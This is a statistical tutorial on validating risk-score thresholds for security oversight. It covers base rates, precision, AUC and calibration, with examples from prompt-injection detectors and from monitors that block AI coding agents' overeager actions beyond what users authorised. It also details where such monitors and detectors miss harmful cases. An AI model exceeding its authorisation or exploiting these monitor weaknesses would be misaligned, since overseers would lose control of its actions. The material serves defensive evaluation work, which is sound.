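# Setting and validating decision thresholds for automated risk scores in security oversight

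## Risk scores, thresholds and the errors they produce

A risk score is a number that an automated system gives to a case. A higher number means the case is more likely to be harmful or would do more serious harm. The case might be a software flaw, a connection on a company network, a prompt on its way to a language model, or a command an AI agent is about to run. Organisations rely on these scores because there are far more cases than people can look at. A threshold turns the score into a decision. The system flags every case that scores at or above the threshold and lets the rest through. Flagging can mean blocking the case or sending it to a person.

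Hardly any risk score separates harmful cases from harmless ones without mistakes. Some harmful cases fall below the threshold and some harmless ones land above it, and whoever sets the threshold is choosing how many of each to accept. These mistakes are easy to count, but the counts are harder to interpret, mainly because the usefulness of a flag depends heavily on how common harmful cases are in that setting, which can't be determined from the score.

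### What the number means

A score may express a rank, a probability or a degree of severity, and the number alone gives no hint which.

Prompt screening mostly produces rankings. A screening model looks for prompt injection, which is text written to override a language model's instructions. In the setup that Shire and Kim (2026) evaluate in *PIDS-Bench*, the screening model sits in front of the language model and either forwards a prompt or permanently blocks it. For such a system, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates the question of whether adversarial prompts score higher than benign ones from the question of whether a given threshold blocks too many legitimate prompts. Neither question requires a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of an attack, and users shouldn't assume that it does.

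In vulnerability management, teams can use both severity and probability scores to decide which known software flaws to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, with "high" starting at 7.0 and "critical" at 9.0 in its current versions. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that CVSS is not a measure of risk. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability of exploitation attempts within 30 days. *Assessing vulnerability risks with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2023), from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes two flaws in one application that both had a severity of 9.8 but had EPSS probabilities of about 1% and about 0.08%. A team with a severity threshold of 9 would treat the two as equally urgent.

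Reviews of AI agents' actions also use severity scales. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had a model grade sessions of its coding agent for harm from 0 to 10. A 0 was a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, a 7 was damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. Anthropic used 7 as a severity threshold and reported how many sessions scored at or above it.

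Some reviewers of agent actions don't produce a score. The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block an action. It still has something like a threshold, because its developers can make it stricter or more lenient by changing its instructions. It also produces false positives and false negatives, as a score with an explicit cutoff does.

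### One example, three scorers

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful. Three scorers rate every action from 0 to 1.

| Scorer | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 for all 1,000 actions (20 harmful) | none |
| B | 0.5 for 30 actions (15 harmful) | 0.005 for 970 actions (5 harmful) |
| C | 0.95 for the same 30 actions | 0.30 for the same 970 actions |

Separation is how far apart the scores of harmful and harmless cases are. The usual measure, the AUC, depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

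Scorer A is perfectly calibrated on these data, since 2% of the actions are harmful, but it does not separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Scorer B is calibrated and does separate them. Half of the actions in its upper group are harmful, matching their stated probability, as are about 0.5% of those in its lower group. Scorer C ranks the actions exactly as B does, so it has the same AUC, but its scores are badly wrong as probabilities. Only about one in 200 of the actions it scores at 0.30 is harmful. The Brier score, which measures the error in stated probabilities, distinguishes B from C.

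C becomes a problem in practice when someone applies a threshold chosen for another scorer. At 0.5, B and C flag the same 30 actions. At 0.25, B still flags those 30, but C flags all 1,000 and A flags none. A threshold that works for one scorer can therefore fail badly on another, even when both rank the actions in the same order of suspicion.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Take scorer B with a threshold of 0.5. Every action ends up in one of four cells.

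| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 (true positives) | 15 (false positives) | 30 |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | 965 (true negatives) | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are in fact harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- The **detection rate** is the share of harmful cases that the system flags: 15 of 20, or 75%. Other names for it are recall and true-positive rate.
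- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the system flags: 15 of 980, or about 1.5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful: 15 of 30, or 50%.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both involve the same 15 harmless actions that were flagged. The false-positive rate is their share of all harmless actions, while precision depends on their share of all flags. Half of this system's flags are false alarms, although a false-positive rate of 1.5% makes it sound almost never wrong.

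Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless here. B gets 980 of 1,000 actions right (15 correctly flagged and 965 correctly passed), but a system that never flags anything also gets 980 right and catches no harm.

Moving a threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If B's threshold drops to 0.005, the system catches the five harmful actions it had missed but also flags all 965 remaining harmless ones. Real scores usually allow finer adjustments, but the trade-off is the same, and it also applies to yes-or-no classifiers. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, which is instructed to err towards blocking, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real "overeager" ones, in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. A second, more careful stage re-examines whatever the first one flags. With both stages running,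 the false-positive rate fell to 0.4%, but the share of missed overeager actions rose to 17%.

### What a lower base rate does to precision

Suppose harmful actions become ten times rarer, so that the base rate is 0.2%, while both of B's error rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 actions, 20 are now harmful and 9,980 harmless. B still catches 75% of the harmful actions, which is 15, and flags about 1.5% of the harmless ones, which is about 153. Precision is therefore 15 out of 168, or about 9%. The scorer is no worse at telling harmful from harmless actions, but about ten of every eleven flags are now false.

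In general, with *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

B's detection rate is 49 times its false-positive rate, so a harmful action is 49 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. At a base rate of 2%, there are also 49 harmless actions for every harmful one, so a flag is right half the time. At 0.2%, there are 499 harmless actions for every harmful one, and precision falls to about 9%. Getting back to 50% would take a false-positive rate of about 0.15%, a tenth of B's. Better detection would hardly help, because even if B caught every harmful action at its present false-positive rate, precision would rise only to about 12%.

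The calculation assumes that the kinds of harmful and harmless cases stay the same when the proportion of harmful cases changes. If harmless cases in a new setting also look more like attacks, the false-positive rate rises and precision falls further.

### Axelsson's argument

Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins in computer logs, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its error rates while ignoring how rare the condition is. The figures below come from the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which calls the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate" and precision the "Bayesian detection rate".

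Axelsson's scenario is a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. If ten records count as one event, there are 100,000 events a day and the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision is 58%. If the false-positive rate is one in 1,000, which most people would still call low, the installation gets about 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones, and precision is about 2%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. Several detectors with published results at the time had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher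 than the scenario required, although a few came close to the requirement.

The inputs are assumptions, and the paper describes its probabilities as subjective. But the conclusion requires only that intrusions be very rare among events, and changing the base rate by a factor of two or three does not change it.

Axelsson believed that an operator who sees mostly false alarms soon learns to ignore all alarms. He suggested that even a 50% share of false alarms would be too high for most operators, and by that standard scorer B would produce too many at its original base rate. This is a weaker part of the argument, because no experiments in computer security supported it and the evidence came from power stations, paper mills and similar plants.

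In a recent experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent that asked permission for its actions, and replaced one of the permission prompts with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Permission prompts aren't alarms, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and the company was making a case for its automated alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if long runs of harmless prompts wear down attention.

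When harmful events are rare, a high probability that an unflagged event is harmless offers almost no reassurance about a detector. Axelsson also calculated this probability and found it close to 100% whatever the detection rate. At a base rate of 2 in 100,000, even a detector that never raises an alarm would score 99.998%. In the running example, 99.5% of the actions that B leaves unflagged are harmless, yet B misses a quarter of all harmful actions.

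### Test sets and real traffic

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the base-rate fallacy persists despite the publicity it has received, and that the field still lacks a clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate. One reason is that researchers need many attacks to test a detector on, so they build test sets in which attacks are common. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall for rare events, but warns that both can mislead when the rare class is overrepresented in the test set.

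*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of systems for detecting compromised or anomalous AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. The paper also tested its own detectors, including a simple statistical model with an AUC of 0.879, which means it scored a random attacked session above a random clean one almost nine times in ten. The model caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of clean sessions. On the study's test set, where about half the sessions were attacks, those rates imply a precision of about 80%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one, and if 0.1% were attacks, it would be 0.4%.

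That detector and scorer B face the same 2% base rate and have almost the same detection rate, but B's precision is 50% because its false-positive rate is 1.5% instead of 19%. Another detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested caught fewer attacks, 68%, but flagged only 4.5% of clean sessions. Its precision at a 2% base rate was 24%, three times that of the first detector.

For real systems, the base rate needed for this calculation is often missing, or its denominator is unclear. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where actions need no approval. The other 720 went to an automated reviewer, which denied 7. The denial rate is therefore about 1% of reviewed actions or 0.07% of all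 actions, and the base rate of harm presumably also differs between the two groups. Ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous actions to test on, so the team measured detection on partly synthetic cases. The share of harmful actions in such a test set can't be used to estimate the share in deployment.

The base rate is also missing from the results for the two-stage classifier that Anthropic described, which had a false-positive rate of 0.4% and missed 17% of overeager actions. The first figure comes from 10,000 real actions and the second from 52 that staff had picked out as harmful, so together they do not show what share of actions in real use are harmful. If that share were 2%, about 81% of the classifier's blocks would be correct. At 0.2%, about 29% would be correct, and at 0.02%, about 4%.

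## Testing whether a score separates harmful from harmless cases

Before choosing a threshold, evaluators must check that harmful cases tend to score higher than harmless ones. If both kinds of case have the same distribution of scores, every threshold flags the same share of each, so the detection rate equals the false-positive rate and precision equals the base rate. Flagging by score is then no better than picking cases at random, and moving the threshold only changes how many are picked.

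The test requires cases already labelled harmful or harmless. The table shows the usual measures of separation for the three scorers from the running example.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the two histograms | 100% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Gap between mean scores | 0 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Standardised difference | undefined | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
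| AUC | 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Detection rate with at most 5% false positives | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Detection rate with at most 1% false positives | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### What each measure means

The simplest check is a picture. Draw one histogram for the harmful cases and one for the harmless cases, scale each to a total of 100%, and see how much they overlap. Without the scaling, 20 harmful actions would be almost invisible beside 980 harmless ones. The overlap index adds up the shared part:

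overlap = sum over all score bins of min(share of harmful cases in the bin, share of harmless cases in the bin)

B's upper group holds 75% of the harmful actions and 1.5% of the harmless ones, and its lower group holds the remaining 25% and 98.5%. The overlap is therefore 1.5% + 25% = 26.5%. *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* notes that stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the index as long as the scores stay in the same order. So C has the same overlap as B. With finely graded scores, the estimate also depends on bin width.

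The gap between mean scores is easier to compute but harder to interpret. B averages 0.376 on harmful actions and 0.013 on harmless ones, a gap of 0.36. C's gap is 0.48, but only because its two values lie further apart on the scale. A larger raw gap therefore doesn't mean a better score unless both scores are calibrated probabilities, in which case the gap equals the Brier skill score.

Dividing the gap by the typical spread of the scores removes the dependence on scale. The result is the standardised difference, or Cohen's *d*:

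*d* = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / *s*

Here *s* is the pooled standard deviation, the square root of [(*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₀ − 1)*s*₀²] / (*n*₁ + *n*₀ − 2), with subscript 1 for harmful cases and 0 for harmless ones. Scorers B and C both have a *d* of 5.4. For scorer A, *d* is undefined because *s* is zero.

A *d* of 5.4 is very large, but it is misleading here. If both groups had bell-shaped scores with equal spread, the AUC would be Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a *d* of 5.4 would imply an AUC above 0.999. The actual AUC is 0.867. The pooled standard deviation is tiny, which inflates *d*, because it comes mostly from the 980 harmless actions, 965 of which share a single score. Many risk scores are similarly concentrated near the bottom of their range. In simulations with skewed and unequally spread data, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026),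 in *Not normal*, found that *d* itself remained a good estimate of the difference in means, but that probabilities and overlaps derived from it by formula could be badly biased. Computing those directly from the scores is safer.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. For B it is 75% − 1.5%, or about 0.73. It gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false positives. In the running example, one point of false positives is about ten harmless actions, while one point of detection is a fifth of a harmful action, so the threshold that maximises this distance may not be one that anyone would choose.

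The AUC compares every harmful case with every harmless one:

AUC = P(harmful score > harmless score) + ½ P(harmful score = harmless score)

The 20 harmful and 980 harmless actions form 19,600 pairs. Under B, the harmful action scores higher in 14,475 pairs, ties in 5,050 and scores lower in 75. Counting each tie as half gives 17,000 of 19,600, an AUC of 0.867. Under A, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 means the score tends to rank harmless actions above harmful ones, and the first thing to check for is a reversed scale.

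"AUC" stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The base rate does not affect the curve, because the detection rate is a share of harmful cases only and the false-positive rate is a share of harmless cases only.

The precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate, does depend on the base rate. B's curve has two points, one with 50% precision at a 75% detection rate and one with 2% precision when it flags everything. The area, computed in steps, is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.38. A score with no information has an area equal to the base rate, here 0.02. If the base rate fell to 0.2%, B's AUC would still be 0.867, but its precision-recall area would drop to about 0.07. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall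 Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can be misleading when harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones. However, precision-recall areas can't be compared between test sets with different shares of harmful cases.

The last measure in the table is the closest to how people use a score. It is the share of harmful cases flagged at the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, B catches 75% of harmful actions. With a limit of 1% it catches none, because 15 harmless actions share the top score with the 15 harmful ones, and any threshold that flags one group also flags the other and exceeds the limit. ROC software often joins the points of the curve with straight lines, so it would report 49% for B at a 1% false-positive rate. The system could reach that figure only by flagging about two thirds of its top group at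 random.

### How a high AUC can hide poor detection

The AUC is the detection rate averaged equally over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Someone who can tolerate at most 1% false positives will use only the first hundredth of that range. A score could detect nothing there and still have an AUC of 0.99 if it detected everything beyond it.

An AUC can also make a score look worse than it is. Calignano, Perugini and colleagues (2026), in *How do my distributions differ?*, use an example of two distributions with the same mean of 10, one bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 2 and the other spread evenly from 0 to 20. If harmless cases followed the first and harmful cases the second, the AUC would be 0.5, yet a threshold of 16 would catch 20% of harmful cases while flagging only about 0.1% of harmless ones. An AUC near 0.5 is a strong warning, but the histograms are worth checking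 before the score is discarded.

Researchers in other fields had the same problem earlier. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) cites 2022 work by Carlini and colleagues on attacks meant to reveal whether a given record was in a model's training data. Some of these attacks scored well on average accuracy but identified no records at realistic thresholds, and Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting detection at false-positive rates below 0.1%.

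A detection rate at one very strict threshold is noisy, since a handful of harmless cases determines where the threshold falls. One compromise is the partial AUC, which covers only the tolerable range of false-positive rates. Another, used in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), puts the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as 1% to 10%.

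AUC and the detection rate under a strict false-positive limit can move in opposite directions. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) studied activation probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. One probe predicted whether a model would refuse a request. Retraining it to do well at false-positive rates up to 10% lowered its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold meant for a 10% limit, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data, and a similar attempt at a 5% limit made detection worse.

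Gao also reports a probe for hijacked agents with an AUC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant for 5% false positives. These two results are not directly comparable. The probe flagged no harmless cases either, so the threshold was stricter than intended. The AUC also described single attempts, while the detection rate described tasks that the agent attempted ten times each. This matters because false alarms accumulate over attempts. If each of ten independent attempts at a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the task has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one. Separation should therefore be measured on the unit the system will flag, whether that is an action, a session or a task.

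### Prompt-injection detectors at strict thresholds

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* shows how large the difference between overall ranking and strict detection can be. The researchers trained detectors on 694 prompts, 504 of them attacks, from three public collections. The detectors used TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are, BGE text embeddings, or one of two fine-tuned language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They repeated the training on three random splits of the data and averaged the results.

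They then tested the detectors on held-out prompts from the same collections and on three new sets. Half the prompts in each new set are attacks. The two new sets on prompt injection are a "standard" set of 3,986 prompts and a "hard-negative" set of 678, whose harmless prompts contain words typical of attacks, such as "ignore" or "system".

| Test set | Detector | AUC | Detection at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
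|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections | DeBERTa | 0.986 | 74% | 94% | 97% |
| Hard-negative | TF-IDF | 0.923 | 23% | 54% | 75% |
| Hard-negative | DeBERTa | 0.878 | 35% | 60% | 64% |
| Standard | RoBERTa | 0.840 | 10% | 31% | 47% |
| Standard | BGE | 0.803 | 6% | 24% | 41% |
| Standard | Expert gate | 0.769 | 0% | 7% | 7% |

On the standard set, the BGE detector had an AUC of 0.803, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught 6% of attacks. The "expert gate", which passes uncertain prompts from one model to another, caught none. LLM Guard, an existing security tool tested without retraining, caught 33% of attacks in the standard set at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the detectors selected for comparison with it. On the hard-negative set, it caught 0.3% at the same rate and none at 1%.

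Some of these figures are more reliable than others. A 1% false-positive rate is about 20 of the 1,993 harmless prompts in the standard set, but only about three prompts in the hard-negative set. The test set from the original collections has only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit there allows no false positives. DeBERTa's apparent advantage over TF-IDF on the hard-negative set is also uncertain, because its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the three splits.

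Poor calibration is unlikely to explain the detection rates in the table, although the researchers suspect it caused most of the failures at strict thresholds. They did not test this. They read the rates off the ROC curve for each test set, which depends only on the order of the scores. Temperature scaling, the correction they suggest, changes the stated probabilities but not their order, so it would leave every rate unchanged. The failures occur because some harmless prompts score higher than most attacks. Poor calibration could still harm a system that uses a fixed cutoff such as 0.5.

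### Risky topics or harmful requests

A score can separate the harmful and harmless cases in a test set very well without measuring harm. If the harmful requests are mostly about malware and weapons and the harmless ones are about everyday matters, a score that detects dangerous topics will get excellent test results. In use, it will also flag requests from an analyst who wants to understand a piece of malware in order to remove it.

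Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested activation probes for this weakness on five open-weight language models. To build each probe, Schwarz averaged the model's activations over 100 harmful requests and over 100 ordinary instructions, then took the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. A new request's score is how far its activations point in that direction. Schwarz used separate requests to choose which layer of the model to read and to set a threshold that would catch about 95% of harmful requests.

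The first, broad test used 320 other harmful requests and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals. The second used matched pairs. The requests in each pair have the same topic and similar wording, but one asks for help with a harmful action and the other with legitimate work. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one. The 450 pairs were divided into four sets, and the main set had 70 pairs.

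| Scoring method | AUC, broad test | AUC, 70 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes (five models) | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Short character sequences only | 0.987 | 0.567 |
| Words and word pairs only | 0.976 | 0.535 |

The table shows that counting words was enough to reach an AUC of 0.976 on the broad test, so a high result there is weak evidence that a score can recognise harm. On the matched pairs, the same method was barely better than chance. The activation probes could still tell the requests apart to some extent, but far less well than the broad test had suggested. A team can check its own test set by running a simple word-based classifier on it. If the classifier does almost as well as the risk score, the set is too easy.

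The probes did better within pairs than their AUCs imply, giving the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a threshold has to work across pairs. Suppose the harmless and harmful requests score 2 and 3 on one topic, and 5 and 6 on another. Both pairs are ordered correctly, but a threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scores 3 also flags the harmless one that scores 5. With Schwarz's original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the main set and blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The same thresholds had blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

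Thresholds that fail on new traffic are a separate problem and explain only part of this result. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the others, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other classifiers trained on the same original requests blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

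Schwarz set four criteria in advance for calling this a failure: a drop in AUC of more than 0.10, better-than-chance ranking within pairs, an average error above 20% even with new thresholds, and a confirmed problem at the original threshold. Confidence intervals had to support each one. Three of the five probes met all four criteria, and two gave mixed results. The AUC also fell for every model on the other three sets of pairs.

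The pairs are artificial and no second person labelled them. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but rated the two requests as similarly worded in only 72% of pairs. The pairs also can't show how often a probe would block legitimate users, since that depends on how many of those users ask about risky topics. The result matters most for products where users routinely ask such questions, like a security assistant.

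### Confidence intervals and when to reject a score

Every measure of separation is an estimate, and when harmful cases are scarce it can be a rough one. A confidence interval for the AUC starts with two sets of shares. For each harmful case, find the share of harmless cases that it outscores, counting ties as half, and call the variance of these shares *V*₁. For each harmless case, find the share of harmful cases that outscore it, and call that variance *V*₀. Then:

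standard error = √(*V*₁/*n*₁ + *V*₀/*n*₀)

The standard error for B is 0.050. The 20 harmful actions account for more than 99% of its square, so labelling another thousand harmless actions would hardly reduce the standard error.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives intervals that are too narrow for small samples and high AUCs. A better method is to compute the interval for ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)), with a margin of 1.96 × standard error / (AUC × (1 − AUC)), and convert its ends back to AUCs. For B, this gives a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.94.

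Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, compared this method with simpler ones in simulations. Its 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time with two harmless cases for every harmful one, and only slightly less often at nine to one. Their own shortcut, which needs only the AUC and the total number of cases, did well when the two groups were the same size, but at nine to one its intervals typically contained the true value only 76% of the time. Applied to B, which has 49 harmless actions for every harmful one, the shortcut gives an interval of 0.84 to 0.89, about a quarter as wide as it should be. Free software such as the *pROC* package (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) computes intervals for full and partial AUCs and for single thresholds.

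An exact binomial interval is enough for a detection rate at a threshold fixed beforehand. For B, which detected 15 out of 20, the interval is 51% to 91%. For most other measures, the usual method is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement thousands of times and records how much the result varies. Each draw has to keep related cases together. Schwarz resampled whole pairs, and a team with many actions per session should resample whole sessions. Treating related cases as independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

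A permutation test checks whether the separation could be due to chance. It shuffles the harmful and harmless labels many times and counts how often the score separates the shuffled labels at least as well as the real ones. Calignano and colleagues give the *p*-value as (count + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1). With enough cases, though, even a trivial separation will give a small *p*-value.

How much separation is enough to be useful is a matter of judgement, and that judgement should be made before the results are in. Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken (2025), in *Ready to ROC?*, reject the common practice of calling an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 "acceptable" and 0.8 to 0.9 "good", because the right minimum depends on what the method costs and the consequences of its errors. They recommend setting and justifying the smallest worthwhile value in advance. Gao did this with detection rates, requiring at least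 80% at each false-positive limit, and no monitor met that requirement at both the 5% and 10% limits.

For a security score, the minimum should normally be a detection rate at the highest false-positive rate the operation can bear. The decision then depends on where the confidence interval lies:

- If the whole interval is below the minimum, reject the score.
- If the whole interval is above it, go on to choosing a threshold.
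- If the interval includes the minimum, collect more harmful cases before deciding.

Suppose the team requires a score to catch at least 80% of harmful actions. With a limit of 2% false positives, B's interval is 51% to 91%, so the team can't tell whether B meets that minimum. With a limit of 1%, B catches none of the 20 harmful actions and its interval is 0 to 17%, so the team should reject it. With only 20 harmful cases, an AUC interval that includes 0.5 may only mean that the test was too small, but a narrow interval around 0.5 is good evidence that the score ranks no better than chance. The same minimum should apply to harmless cases that resemble attacks if the system will see many of them.

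A system may contain the information needed to separate harmful from harmless cases even if a score based on it fails to do so. When Schwarz trained new classifiers on matched pairs from three of the models, they reached AUCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs held out from training. Text-only classifiers trained the same way reached 0.91 to 0.96, so the wording partly indicated which cases were harmful. But a probe trained without the matched pairs also did well, with an AUC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the main set. It used a larger and more varied collection of requests and corrected for how activations vary together.

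## Testing whether a score can be read as a probability: calibration and the Brier score

Scorers B and C rank the 1,000 actions identically, but only B's scores can be read as probabilities. Someone who only needs a cutoff and has labelled cases to choose it with can ignore this difference. It matters to anyone who multiplies a score by the cost of an incident, compares the scores of two products, or takes a score of 0.02 to mean the risk is low.

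### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of harm that the scorer assigns to case *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the case is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The Brier score ranges from 0 for a perfect scorer to 1 for a scorer that is always certain and always wrong. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the measure for weather forecasts in 1950. His original version gives twice this value for yes-or-no events.

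The squaring gives scorers a reason to be honest. Suppose a share *q* of some kind of action is harmful, and a scorer gives every such action the probability *p*. Its expected Brier score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*. The scorer therefore does best by stating the true frequency. Statisticians call a measure with this property strictly proper.

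The mean absolute error, a plausible alternative, lacks this property. Its expected value is *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 0 whenever *q* is below one half. A developer who tuned a risk score on absolute error would get the best expected score by giving a zero to every action that is more likely harmless than harmful, which in security is nearly all of them.

### Why a low Brier score can mean very little

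A scorer that knows nothing about individual cases can still state the base rate *b* every time. Setting both *p* and *q* to *b* in the formula above gives a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is the natural reference point. The Brier skill score is the proportion by which a scorer improves on it:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (*b*(1 − *b*))

At a base rate of 2%, the reference is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.

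| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0196 | 0.0125 | 0.103 |
| Skill score | 0 | 0.36 | −4.2 |

Scorer A gives every action the base rate as its score, so its skill is zero. For B, each of the 30 actions scored at 0.5 adds a squared error of 0.25 whether it is harmful or not, for a total of 7.5. The five harmful actions scored at 0.005 add 4.95, and the 965 harmless actions with the same score add 0.02. These sum to 12.47, and dividing by the 1,000 actions gives a Brier score of 0.0125. C's squared errors sum to 102.9, of which 86.9 comes from harmless actions scored at 0.30.

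Readers need the base rate of the test set to interpret a vendor's Brier score, because the score can be low simply because harmful actions are rare. All three Brier scores here look low on a scale from 0 to 1, but a scorer that gives every action a zero would get 0.02, about a fifth of C's score. That scorer would never catch a harmful action, while C catches 75% of them at a threshold of 0.5. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, the all-zero scorer's Brier score would be 0.001.

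The skill score solves that problem, but a score with negative skill can still be informative. C's ranking is as good as B's, but its skill is −4.2 because its probabilities are wrong. Positive skill also doesn't guarantee that a score suits a particular job, because the Brier score in effect averages over all possible trade-offs between misses and false alarms, including many that no operator would choose.

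### Two ways to split the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate the two problems. Group the cases by the probability they received. Let group *k* have *n*ₖ cases, a stated probability *p*ₖ and an observed share of harmful cases *o*ₖ. Then:

Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

The first term, reliability, measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so a high value is bad. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups' actual shares of harm are from the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the base rate. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses the same split for language models that judge safety, but calls the first term "calibration".

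| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0000 | 0.0904 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Brier score | 0.0196 | 0.0125 | 0.1029 |

B and C have the same resolution because they sort the actions into the same two groups. They differ only in the reliability term, so C can be repaired by adjusting its numbers. The same adjustment would not help A, which has no reliability error to correct. With finely graded scores, the groups have to be bins that each cover a range of probabilities, and the three terms then add up to the Brier score only approximately.

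A second split, due to the psychologist J. Frank Yates, needs no groups. Write *p̄* for the mean stated probability and *G* for the gap between the mean score of harmful cases and the mean score of harmless ones:

Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + Var(*p*) + (*p̄* − *b*)² − 2*b*(1 − *b*)*G*

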